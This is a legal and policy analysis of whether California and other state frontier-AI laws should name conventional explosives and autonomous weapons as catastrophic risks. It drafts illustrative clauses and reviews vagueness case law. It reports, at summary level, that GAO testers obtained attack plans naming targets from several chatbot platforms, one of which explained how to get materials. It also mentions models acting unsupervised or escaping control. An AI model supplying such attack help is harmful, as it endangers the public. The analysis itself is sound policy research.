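### Reasons for leaving conventional weapons out

Far more people know how to use a rifle or build a crude bomb than know how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so a model has less to add about conventional weapons. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its reply after the Las Vegas explosion, and the statutes' exclusion for public information rests on the same idea.

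The argument works well for firearms and simple questions about explosives, but less well for the help that the Boko Haram militants described. Their group had made bombs for years, so they presumably already had access to the common knowledge, yet they said that chatbots made their devices more powerful. The plans that GAO obtained also combined a target, a method and in most cases a time, which no manual does.

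An attacker who knows how to build a bomb still has to obtain the ingredients, assemble them without dying and get the device to its target. A chatbot cannot ship chemicals, and in the Palm Springs case the most important alleged contribution was several sacks' worth of ammonium nitrate.

A model can explain where to find materials, though, as one platform eventually did for GAO. And some attackers can easily get materials, including militants in a war zone, thieves with access to a quarry's explosives, and anyone in the United States who can buy a rifle and a commercial drone. Firearms are easy to get, but firing one into a crowd also takes little skill, so a model can add little beyond tactics.

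Together, these two arguments suggest that uplift varies a great deal within the category. It is probably small for mass shootings but could be substantial for improving explosives, arming and coordinating drones, or finding the weak points of a power grid, which require technical knowledge that few attackers have.

**A lower ceiling on harm.** An infectious agent can spread from the people it first infects to millions of others, while a bomb harms only those within its reach. If a model made a biological attack and a bombing more likely by the same amount, the added danger from the biological attack would be much greater, so a developer with limited testing time would sensibly start there. This difference is a weaker reason to leave conventional weapons out of the statutes' definition, because the statutes treat every harm above the threshold alike and would count a nerve agent attack that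 killed 51 people.

Frontier AI laws regulate general-purpose models. But autonomous weapons typically run on narrow AI built for the purpose, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed. Training a small program to recognise vehicles from the air doesn't take 10^26 computing operations.

The committee made this observation in a footnote explaining why the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by nearly 100 experts, leaves out lethal autonomous weapons. The committee did not find that frontier models add nothing to the danger from such weapons, and it did not present the observation as a reason for SB 53's list.

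The main reply is that general models can help to build narrow ones. They write software, and the software in an armed drone includes code for navigation, recognising targets and coordinating with other drones. Someone who could never have written that code might get it from a frontier model. The AI in the resulting weapon would be narrow even though its design came from a general system. The committee's own chemical weapons example also involved a narrow system, yet chemical weapons are on the list. The committee described researchers who altered an AI system for designing new drugs so that it searched for toxic compounds, and who obtained 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours.

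General models are starting to act as well as advise. According to the same analysis, developers and researchers had tested AI agents, "with some success", on tasks that included software development and controlling robots. One platform in GAO's test suggested a drone attack and produced a simulated image of it. But carrying out such an attack takes far more than suggesting it, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether a frontier model can direct armed drones against people or write working targeting software.

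The reply therefore shows that the narrow-systems argument is incomplete, but not how large the danger is. The practical stakes are also smaller than they first appear, because the present definitions already cover a frontier model that kills unsupervised and leave out only a person who uses a frontier model to build an autonomous weapon.

### When nobody has tested for a danger

Evidence may be scarce partly because there have been few tests. Leading developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so their most thorough evaluations do too. The state definitions list much the same dangers, so companies have little legal reason to test whether their models help with explosives or drones. Legislators then see little evidence of such help, which gives them a reason to leave the definitions as they are.

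August Pfluger, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, has pointed to the same lack of knowledge. In March 2026 he asked GAO to assess how malicious actors use generative and agentic AI, writing that the challenges of countering these threats "are not well understood", according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026).

The argument from missing tests is weak by itself because it would justify adding almost any danger to the laws. Nobody has run a controlled trial on whether models help people derail trains or poison reservoirs either. An untested danger deserves attention only if there is an independent reason to suspect it. GAO's plans and the militants' accounts provide such a reason for explosives and attacks on infrastructure, but the public evidence is thinner for most other conventional weapons.

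The lack of any large attack involving a chatbot is not very reassuring. Attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people are rare in the United States, so we would expect a couple of years without one involving a chatbot even if models had made them somewhat more likely. Smaller incidents are more informative, and in most of them so far, both the model's help and the resulting harm have been modest.

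California's legislators faced this problem with every danger in SB 53. The International AI Safety Report called it an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to prepare. Governor Newsom raised both concerns when he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution without an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

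A legislature would need much better evidence of uplift than anyone has published to justify banning models that help with conventional attacks. It could reasonably require disclosures like those SB 53 requires on weaker evidence, because the disclosures would themselves provide some of the missing evidence.

Even then, a new entry on the list would apply only to a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer can no longer easily claim that help with a vehicle bomb or a substation attack is unforeseeable, because GAO has obtained such help from each of the four most used platforms. The developer could still argue that its model's contribution to the risk is not material, and without a controlled comparison, neither it nor the state would have good evidence about whether that is true.

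## Drafting a clause that names conventional and autonomous weapons

The most direct way to close the gap is to add conventional weapons to the weapon-assistance route, alongside the four CBRN classes. But the term "conventional weapon" alone would be very broad, and the evidence that models help attackers is stronger for explosives and attacks on infrastructure than for rifles. A narrower clause would have to specify which weapons it covers, what the model has to do, which stages of an attack count, and whose lawful work is exempt.

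### Four definitions to borrow from

Borrowing an existing definition is usually safer than inventing one, because lawyers already know how to apply it. The main candidates come from gun law, export control, state criminal law and military policy, but each fits its original purpose better than it fits a frontier AI law.

In federal gun law, the U.S. Code's *§ 921. Definitions* applies the term "destructive device" to explosive, incendiary and poison gas bombs, grenades, mines and similar devices, and to rockets and missiles with more than a very small charge. The term also covers most guns with a bore of more than half an inch, and sets of parts for making any of these weapons. A truck bomb, a pipe bomb and a grenade carried by a drone would all qualify.

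Nearly all rifles and pistols fall outside the federal term "destructive device" because their bore is too small. A state that wanted to include mass shootings could instead use the wider federal term "firearm", which covers rifles and pistols but also silencers and starter guns. Commercial blasting charges are generally not destructive devices, because they are not designed as weapons. The definition also excludes any device that the US Attorney General finds unlikely to be used as a weapon, and a state that copied this exception would let a federal official narrow its law.

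The federal government controls exports of military equipment through a much longer list, *The United States Munitions List* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers bombs, missiles, armed drones, control systems that let drones swarm, and directed-energy weapons such as high-power lasers. It also covers some body armour, jet engines, training simulators and related technical data, which have little to do with mass-casualty attacks. It leaves out ordinary semi-automatic rifles. It is unclear whether the list covers home-made bombs, because it includes "bombs" but mentions improvised explosive devices in a separate entry on equipment for handling or detonating them.

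Section 11417 of California's Penal Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, takes a different approach. It defines "weapon of mass destruction" to include chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological agents, and also any aircraft, vessel or vehicle that a person uses to cause widespread death or great bodily injury through a fire, an explosion or the release of an agent. The second part of this definition depends on the attacker's intent and method, so it needs less updating as technology changes.

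It also produces odd results. A truck bomb is a weapon of mass destruction, but the same explosives in a rucksack are not, and neither is a truck that someone drives into a crowd. The vehicle must be of a kind described in section 34500 of the Vehicle Code, which deals mostly with heavy trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, so a bomb in an ordinary car, like the one in Palm Springs, might not count. New York and Illinois have their own criminal codes, so they would have to write their own versions.

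The obvious source for a definition of autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it, with no more input from an operator. A system still counts if an operator can step in and stop an attack. The definition would therefore cover self-directed drones that an attacker supervises over a video feed, a case the current provision on unsupervised crime probably misses.

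Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or a specific group of them. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By analogy, a drone that attacks one named politician would be semi-autonomous, while a drone that attacks anyone in police uniform would be autonomous.

A state that copied only the directive's definition would leave out its exclusions for mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, which are in the directive's opening section. The copied definition might then accidentally cover land mines, because an armed mine goes off without an operator.

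The 2023 wording may also be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and called for annual reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Anyone copying the definition should first check whether a new version has replaced it.

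CSIS wants the updated definition to treat a software "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, a state law that automatically followed the directive might start to cover targeting software, including a frontier model used for targeting, without a vote in the state legislature.

No settled alternative exists. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. A state would do better to write the definition into its own statute than to refer to the directive.

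The table shows how the four definitions would treat some weapons that an attacker might use.

| Weapon | Destructive device | Munitions List | Penal Code 11417 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic rifle | No, if the bore is half an inch or less | No | No | No |
| Home-made bomb in a rucksack | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Truck bomb | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Piloted drone dropping grenades | Yes, the grenades | Yes | Only if a drone is an "aircraft" | No |
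| Explosive drone that chooses its targets | Yes, the explosive | Yes | Only if a drone is an "aircraft" | Yes |
| Microwave weapon that a person aims | No | Yes | No | No |

The Munitions List covers new weapons best, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary industry. "Destructive device" covers most of the attacks for which there is some evidence of uplift. Adding a written-out definition of an autonomous weapon would also cover targeting software and drones that carry small-calibre guns and choose their own targets.

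### Expert-level assistance or precise instructions

Naming a weapon does not specify how much a model must contribute. For CBRN weapons, the current test is whether the model provides "expert-level assistance". For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, California's SB 1047 covered a model that conducted an attack or gave "precise instructions" for one.

Help can be precise without being expert. For example, any gun owner could give precise directions for loading a rifle. Expert help can also take forms other than instructions. A model that finds the fault in a drone's targeting software gives expert help, even if it only supplies corrected code.

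"Precise instructions" is easier to apply, because a tester can check a transcript for quantities, steps, places and times. GAO's attack plans would probably meet this standard, since they identified particular buildings and substations. But precise instructions for many conventional weapons are already published, so coverage would depend almost entirely on the exclusion for public information.

"Expert-level" is the better filter for conventional weapons, although the statutes don't define it. A drafter could define it as help that ordinarily requires specialist training or experience with the weapon or with the system under attack. Including the system matters for the substation attack, where the expertise is in knowing which parts of the grid to hit. One part of SB 1047's cyberattack wording is still worth copying, because it counted a model that carried out the attack itself as well as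 one that advised a person.

### Design, acquisition, targeting and use

The current route covers only the "creation or release" of a weapon. "Release" suits a germ or a gas better than a bomb, and neither word clearly covers choosing a target.

Any version of the clause should cover design and manufacture. These include arming a drone, making an explosive more powerful and writing the software for an autonomous weapon, the tasks where uplift is most plausible.

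Targeting matters when attackers already have their weapons. The group in the substation attack may have bought its guns legally, stolen its explosives, and used the model only to plan the attack. In that case, a clause limited to design would not cover the attack. Adding "use" would cover help with operating the weapons, such as timing several charges or flying many drones at once.

The case for covering acquisition is weaker, because advice on where to buy a rifle or a commercial drone is rarely expert-level, and a developer would mostly be assessing ordinary buying advice. Attackers do need materials, though, and one platform in GAO's test eventually explained how to get them. A legislature that wanted to cover acquisition could limit the word to evading legal controls on explosives and their ingredients.

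### Whose lawful work to exempt

The harm threshold already protects many ordinary users. A quarry engineer who asks a model about blasting doesn't normally create a foreseeable and material risk of a mass-casualty attack. The harder cases involve people whose lawful work is to make or use weapons that can kill on that scale.

The existing exclusion for lawful federal activity covers the US military but not state or city police, and it does not clearly cover a private company that designs a missile for an ally. Two kinds of exemption in section 11417 of the Penal Code could serve as models for exempting these groups. According to Counsel Stack's copy, the section exempts certain activities (lawful industrial, agricultural and commercial uses of chemicals) and certain organisations (research bodies that have registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention where the law requires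 it).

An exemption for a type of organisation is easy to check but can protect the wrong people, such as a licensed explosives user who plans a bombing. It is safer to exempt arms makers, police and licensed explosives users only while they act within their legal authority.

Allied governments need different treatment because they don't hold state licences. Exempting every foreign army would protect hostile armies too. The clause could instead count only unlawful attacks, which would exclude an ally's lawful strikes. A state court might then have to decide whether a foreign army had followed the laws of war, which would test the limits of a state's power over defence.

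### An illustrative clause

These choices could produce the following addition to the list of routes. It is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

> Carrying out, or providing expert-level assistance in, the design, manufacture, modification, targeting or use of either of the following, if the resulting attack is unlawful:
>
> (i) a destructive device, as 18 U.S.C. 921(a)(4) defined that term on [date]; or
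>
> (ii) a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if a person can override it.
>
> This paragraph does not cover work for a person whom federal or state law authorises to make or use the weapon, within the limits of that authorisation.

The fixed date stops later federal amendments from changing the state's law. In California, the legislature would also have to add the same words to the Labor Code's separate definition.

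The existing threshold, material contribution requirement and exclusions would still apply. Under these conditions, the results for the six test attacks are as follows.

| Test attack | Present law | With the illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted drones, 60 dead | Outside | **Covered** if the drones carry explosives; outside if they carry ordinary guns or if the model's help was public |
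| 2. Self-directed drones, 60 dead | Covered | **Covered**, even if a person supervises the drones |
| 3. Substations, $1.2 billion damage | Outside | **Covered**, because the group used explosives; outside if it used only rifles |
| 4. New weapon, 80 seriously injured | Outside | Covered only if the weapon counts as a destructive device or chooses its own targets |
| 5. Lawful US strike, 60 dead | Excluded | Excluded |
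| 6. Allied strike, 60 dead | Outside | Outside if the strike is lawful |

The clause would also close two smaller gaps. It would cover a frontier model that was used to write the small targeting program that flies the drones in the second attack, because the model would have given expert help with an autonomous weapon. It would also cover an unsupervised model that sent explosive drones against empty substations.

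The clause covers the allied strike only if the attack was unlawful. The model helped with targeting, and the army probably used bombs or missiles, which are destructive devices. Without the words "if the resulting attack is unlawful," a developer that supplied an ally's army might have to treat the army's ordinary operations as a catastrophic risk.

The clause does not cover a massacre with ordinary rifles, like the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas. A legislature could add firearms, but developers would then have to assess the weapons with which a model probably helps an attacker least.

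### Covering too much and covering too little

Even this fairly narrow clause could cover ordinary engineering. Suppose a film-maker asks a model for code that keeps a drone pointed at a moving cyclist, then publishes the code. A stranger uses it to steer explosives into a crowd. The model has arguably given expert help with the design of a weapon, although the film-maker's request had nothing to do with weapons. The public-information exclusion may not protect the developer, because the code was not public when the model wrote it.

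The Code of Federal Regulations deals with a similar problem by limiting many entries on the Munitions List to items "specially designed" for a military purpose. A state could likewise limit its clause to help with the features that make a device a weapon, such as its warhead, fuse or ability to choose people as targets. The clause would then cover code for picking out a person to attack but not general flight-control code.

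The clause could still cover some lawful defence work. A start-up might begin designing a drone before it has the licence needed to make one, and a university laboratory might build an attack drone to test defences against it. Neither would clearly be acting under an authorisation. The unlawful-attack condition would usually protect them, but not if someone stole the design and used it to kill. A separate exemption for good-faith research would fix this but make the clause longer.

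The opposite mistake is a list that misses new weapons. If the weapon in the fourth test attack injured its 80 victims with microwaves, the clause would not cover it unless it chose its own targets. The drafter could add "any other device that a person designs or adapts to kill or seriously injure many people at once". That would cover the microwave weapon, but lawyers would argue about whether a rifle with a large magazine also qualifies.

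A legislature could also let officials update the list. Under the last category of the Munitions List, an official in charge of defence trade controls can add an article that the list doesn't yet mention, until someone amends the proper category. Similarly, SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of which models the bill covered, subject to approval by a new board. An agency with the power to update a weapons list could act faster than the legislature, and developers would still have a definite list to work from.

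### The case for a list and the case against

A list of weapons gives developers notice of what the law covers. A company that reads "destructive device" knows to hire explosives experts and test whether its model can help build a better bomb. It does not have to guess which dangers a court will later consider serious enough, so a list is also less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than an open-ended clause.

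The list specifies which weapons count, but developers must still decide what "expert-level" means and when a risk is "foreseeable and material". They already face those questions for CBRN weapons, and the new clause would not make the questions harder to answer unless it covered weapons that need little expertise.

None of the three states prescribes a test, so the testing duty is less definite than it seems. A legislature that wanted better evidence would have to require it, for example by making large developers run the controlled comparison missing from the public evidence on conventional weapons. This would go beyond the disclosure duties in the current laws.

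Opponents can also say that any list will become outdated, which is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons than for explosives. Congress enacted the section that now contains the definition of "destructive device" in 1968, and attackers still use bombs and grenades. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system is now subject to yearly review. A definition based on what the weapon does, as in part (ii) of the illustrative clause, should last longer than one based on particular machines, although a legislature would still need to revisit it.

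The more serious objection is that covering more weapons would draw attention away from CBRN and cyber risks. Developers have limited safety staff and limited time to test each model before release. If they spend some of that time on pipe bombs, they may spend less on pathogens, which could do far more harm. The officials who read the companies' reports also have limited time, and a warning about a biological weapon is easier to miss in a longer document.

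Developers can hire explosives specialists without taking virologists off their work, but this only partly answers the objection, because both groups share the same budget, computing power and release schedule. A stronger answer is that the detailed duties apply only to large frontier developers, which can afford more specialists. These companies can also decide how deeply to test each risk, so they could give most of their effort to pathogens and still comply.

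Both sides are predicting how companies would divide their resources, and there seems to be no published study of whether a longer list of risks makes developers test the original ones less well. That effect is most plausible for a broad clause that includes every firearm, and least plausible for one limited to expert help with explosives and autonomous weapons. A legislature could further reduce the added testing work by requiring a conventional-weapons assessment once a year instead of at every release, but a new model could then be on the market for months before its developer assessed whether it helps people build bombs.

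## Restoring SB 1047's comparable-severity clause, and the objection of vagueness

A list of specific weapons can leave out ones that emerge later. The vetoed SB 1047 addressed this by ending its list of "critical harms" with a category for other harms of comparable severity. Restoring that category could cover armed drones, truck bombs and microwave weapons without naming them. But SB 53 measures harm differently from SB 1047, so a legislature can't just copy the old clause. Any replacement also has to be clear enough for developers to know what they must assess.

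### The clause in SB 1047

An early version of the clause appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024. At that point the bill was about "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to enable any of four kinds of harm: mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human, or "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". A harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without one of the very large models the bill regulated.

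In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which later analysed SB 53 as well, proposed a rewrite of SB 1047. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) shows the changes line by line. "Hazardous capability" would become "critical harm", and "threats" of comparable severity would become "harms" of comparable severity. The cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories would cover either mass casualties or $500 million in damage, rather than only the latter.

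The committee also removed the condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without a model. It was concerned that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could have stabbed people just as easily with a knife. The bill's sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the condition with an exclusion for public information.

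In the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August, subparagraph (D) of the definition covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" that are "of comparable severity" to the three categories before it. Legislators left (D) almost unchanged over the summer while tightening other parts of the definition. For example, they required that a model "materially" enable a harm and, in the cyberattack category, that it conduct the attack or give precise instructions.

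The bill gives no example of a harm that only (D) would cover. Its findings mention biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities", but not conventional ones. A piloted drone attack might well have qualified as a comparable harm, but nothing in the text shows that the legislature had such attacks in mind.

### What critics and defenders said

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the criticism that applies most closely to the clause. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harms that third parties caused with their models. The group was attacking the whole bill, but its complaint fits (D) better than the other categories, because only (D) didn't specify how the harm had to come about.

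The committee replied by citing public warnings from AI company leaders and from the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This answered the group's claim that the dangers were imaginary, but not its complaint about breadth. The committee partly agreed with the critics about breadth, calling concerns about workability and clarity important and suggesting that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, might make the defined terms clearer.

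By June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was defending the bill more firmly. The committee wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and that it would stop a developer from using or releasing a model only in extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage. The committee was assuming that (D) would work as a narrow backstop for harms as severe as those in the other categories. That is a fair reading, but a developer's lawyer would have wanted it written into the statute.

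After the veto, the blogger thezvi defended the bill on different grounds in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that most of the required safeguards came down to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. If that's right, an unclear boundary matters less, because a developer could deal with a doubtful case by covering it in its policy. But SB 1047 also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer couldn't comply with that ban just by expanding its policy.

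### The veto and the clause's absence from SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention subparagraph (D) or call the bill vague. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and that it lacked an empirical basis.

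Both sides of this question can cite Newsom's veto message. He praised the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks", which suggests that he might have preferred a list. He also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which is the usual argument for an open-ended clause. Neither remark was about (D), so they don't show that he vetoed the bill because of it. In a statement published by his office, Senator Wiener complained that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

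Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An earlier, smaller version of the bill, recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), would have set up a public computing cluster and protected employees who reported "critical risks". By July the bill also required safety disclosures about "catastrophic risk", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That term had its present definition by September.

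The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 1047, quotes the veto message at length, and lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. It never mentions a comparable-severity clause. It explains that the three routes are on the list because each is a capability that used to require expert knowledge, but it doesn't explain why the list includes no others. The drafters may have feared a vagueness challenge or another veto, or they may never have considered the clause for SB 53, but the analysis doesn't support any of these explanations over the others.

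### Why the old words would not work

SB 1047 set a separate harm threshold for each category. A CBRN weapon had to cause mass casualties, while a cyberattack or autonomous crime had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Subparagraph (D) had no figure, so its threshold was the phrase "comparable severity".

The threshold was not very precise even in 2024, because the bill never defined "mass casualties". The $1.2 billion attack on substations would have been comparable in severity to a $500 million cyberattack, but nobody could have said with confidence whether 60 deaths from piloted drones were enough.

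SB 53 applies one numerical threshold to every route to harm, and its list of routes describes what the model does. The words of SB 1047's clause (D) wouldn't fit that list, because SB 53 covers an incident involving a frontier model "doing any of the following", and a "grave harm" is not something a model does. A drafter could fix the grammar, but the clause would still have two possible meanings, and neither would be very useful.

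On a broad reading, the clause would apply to any harm that crossed the threshold, since all harms that kill more than 50 people are about equally severe. The three listed routes would then be redundant. The definition would cover the piloted drones, but also a train crash caused by faulty signalling code that a model had helped to write. Developers would have to consider every way a general-purpose model might contribute to a disaster, which is what Chamber of Progress said SB 1047 required.

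A court might preserve the list's purpose by reading the clause to cover only harms that arise in the ways already listed, but the clause would then add nothing to the list.

Moving the clause into the threshold wouldn't help either. The definition could refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, more than $1 billion of damage, "or other grave harm of comparable severity". This would make the required amount of harm less certain without adding any routes to the list, so an attack with piloted drones would still fall outside the definition however many people it killed.

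### An anchored version

A workable clause has to keep the numerical threshold and specify how a new route to harm must resemble the existing ones. The following illustration does not come from any bill.

> Carrying out, or assisting in, an unlawful attack on people or property by means other than a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon, if the model's conduct resembles the other conduct on this list in both of these ways: (i) the model supplies knowledge or skill that otherwise takes specialist training or experience to acquire; and (ii) the attack would be significantly more difficult without access to a foundation model.

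Condition (i) comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's explanation for the existing routes. Condition (ii) restores the words that the Assembly committee removed from SB 1047 in June 2024, and in effect requires uplift. It also follows the expert working group that Newsom convened after his veto, which urged policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

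The stabbing robot example is less of a problem for the revived condition than it was in 2024, because SB 53 separately covers a model that commits murder or assault unsupervised, whether or not a person could have done the same thing with a knife.

The clause excludes cyberattacks because the legislature dropped human-directed cyberattacks from SB 53 before passing it. An open-ended clause without this exclusion might accidentally reverse that decision. A legislature that wanted to cover human-directed cyberattacks again should do so openly.

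The table compares the copied and anchored clauses, with SB 53's threshold and exclusions still in force.

| Test attack | Copied clause, read broadly | Copied clause, read narrowly | Anchored clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted drones, 60 dead | Covered | Outside | **Covered** if the model supplied specialist skill and made the attack much easier |
| 2. Self-directed drones, 60 dead | Covered | Covered by the existing route | Covered by the existing route |
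| 3. Substations, $1.2 billion damage | Covered | Outside | **Covered** if the plan needed specialist knowledge of the grid and would have been much harder to make without a model |
| 4. New weapon, 80 seriously injured | Covered | Outside | **Covered** if the person could not easily have designed it without a model |
| 5. Lawful US strike, 60 dead | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 6. Allied strike, 60 dead | Arguable, even if the strike is lawful | Outside | Outside if the strike is lawful |

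The anchored clause covers some attacks that the illustrative named-weapons clause misses. It applies to human-piloted drones carrying ordinary guns, a group attacking substations with only rifles, and a microwave weapon aimed by a person. It would normally not cover a massacre with rifles, because a model has little specialist skill to add. It also excludes accidents, since it requires an unlawful attack.

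This coverage makes the law less certain. A developer knows that a grenade counts under the named-weapons clause, but under the anchored clause it has to judge how much its model helps, and nobody has published a controlled comparison for conventional attacks. Companies might therefore disagree about whether the same kind of attack belongs in their risk assessments.

### Two residual clauses that the Supreme Court struck down

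A law is void for vagueness under due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Opponents of an open-ended clause would probably first cite two Supreme Court decisions that struck down catch-all definitions.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that set a 15-year minimum prison sentence for people who possessed a gun illegally and had at least three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The law's definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. Prosecutors argued that this added clause covered Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

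The Court held the added words void because they combined two kinds of uncertainty. Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate its risk, without considering what the defendant had done. They then had to decide whether that risk was serious enough. The four named crimes were little help because some are much more dangerous than others.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning to deportation. James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions in California, faced removal under a law covering felonies that by their nature involve a substantial risk of force. Deportation is a civil matter, so the case shows that a law can be void for vagueness without imposing criminal punishment. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strictest test because deportation is such a severe penalty. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, went further and argued that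 civil laws in general should not face a weaker test.

The copied clause looks a lot like the one in *Johnson*. It follows a short list of rather different items and covers anything else that is comparably bad.

The anchored clause avoids most of this problem. Its threshold sets how much harm is enough, which the law in *Johnson* never did. Its two conditions concern what a particular model contributes, so no one has to imagine a typical drone attack. The Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. "Significantly more difficult" is such a standard. It leaves room for argument, but testing can provide evidence of whether it is met.

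### The looser test for business regulation

Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. It also said that laws with civil penalties can be less precise than those with criminal penalties, although a law that threatens free speech faces a stricter test.

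Large frontier developers are good candidates for the looser test because they have plenty of lawyers and SB 53 exposes them only to civil penalties they can easily afford, which are far less severe than deportation or 15 years in prison.

Federal workplace safety law is an even closer comparison. Its general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury, without listing the hazards. Like a catastrophic risk assessment, this duty concerns harm that has not yet happened. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida, the company argued that the clause was too vague to apply to its shows. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2014, partly because SeaWorld's own safety procedures showed that it knew of the danger. A developer whose published framework covers explosives would similarly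 struggle to claim that it had no notice of the danger they pose.

The comparison with *Hoffman Estates* is weaker in one respect, because a developer has almost no one to ask what the definition means. The September amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The Department of Technology can now recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no similar task for "catastrophic risk".

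SB 1047 would have provided more help, because from 2027 a state agency would have issued yearly guidance on preventing critical harms, subject to approval by a nine-member board that included a CBRN weapons expert. That guidance could have included examples for subparagraph (D). Restoring an open-ended clause without similar guidance would leave out the part of the scheme that reduced the clause's uncertainty. A legislature that restored the clause could also direct an agency to publish examples each year of attacks that do and don't qualify.

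In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to SB 53's protection for employees who reported a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They called such terms inherently subjective and asked for a bright line. They were objecting to a law with a closed list, and would surely object more forcefully to an open one.

### Reading the general words with the specific ones

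Defenders of an open-ended clause can appeal to a rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*. When general words follow a list of specific things, courts usually read them as covering only things of the same kind. A law on "apples, pears and other produce" probably covers plums but not milk. The rule can save a catch-all phrase from vagueness by giving it limits that the words alone don't have.

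In *Begay v. United States* (2008), seven years before *Johnson*, the Supreme Court tried to narrow the same clause by requiring a crime to resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in degree of risk. It therefore held that drunk driving was not a violent felony. But judges kept disagreeing about what the listed crimes had in common, and in *Johnson* the Court gave up trying to narrow the clause and struck it down as unconstitutionally vague.

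A court would have the same trouble with SB 53's list, because help with a nerve agent, an unsupervised theft and a model's escape from control have no obvious common feature. The committee's explanation about expert knowledge fits the weapons well but escape rather badly, since a model that evades control isn't giving anyone expertise. If the clause required only that new routes be "similar" to these three, judges would have to invent the similarity, whereas the anchored version specifies it.

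The rule can also narrow a clause too much. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered a law against transporting stolen cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". It held that the law didn't cover a stolen aeroplane, because the listed vehicles all travelled on land. Aeroplanes were then fairly new, and an open-ended clause is supposed to cover new machines. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favours a broader reading, but relying on it to decide which weapons count would be unwise.

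### Predicting a harm and judging one that has happened

A developer's duties under SB 53 include assessing catastrophic risks before any harm occurs and deciding after an attack whether the law requires a report.

An attack is easier to assess after it has happened. If someone attacked with piloted drones, investigators could count the dead, examine the weapons and read the pilot's conversations with the model. Under the anchored clause, the main dispute would be how much harder the attack would have been without the model's help. This could still be difficult to settle within the states' short reporting deadlines.

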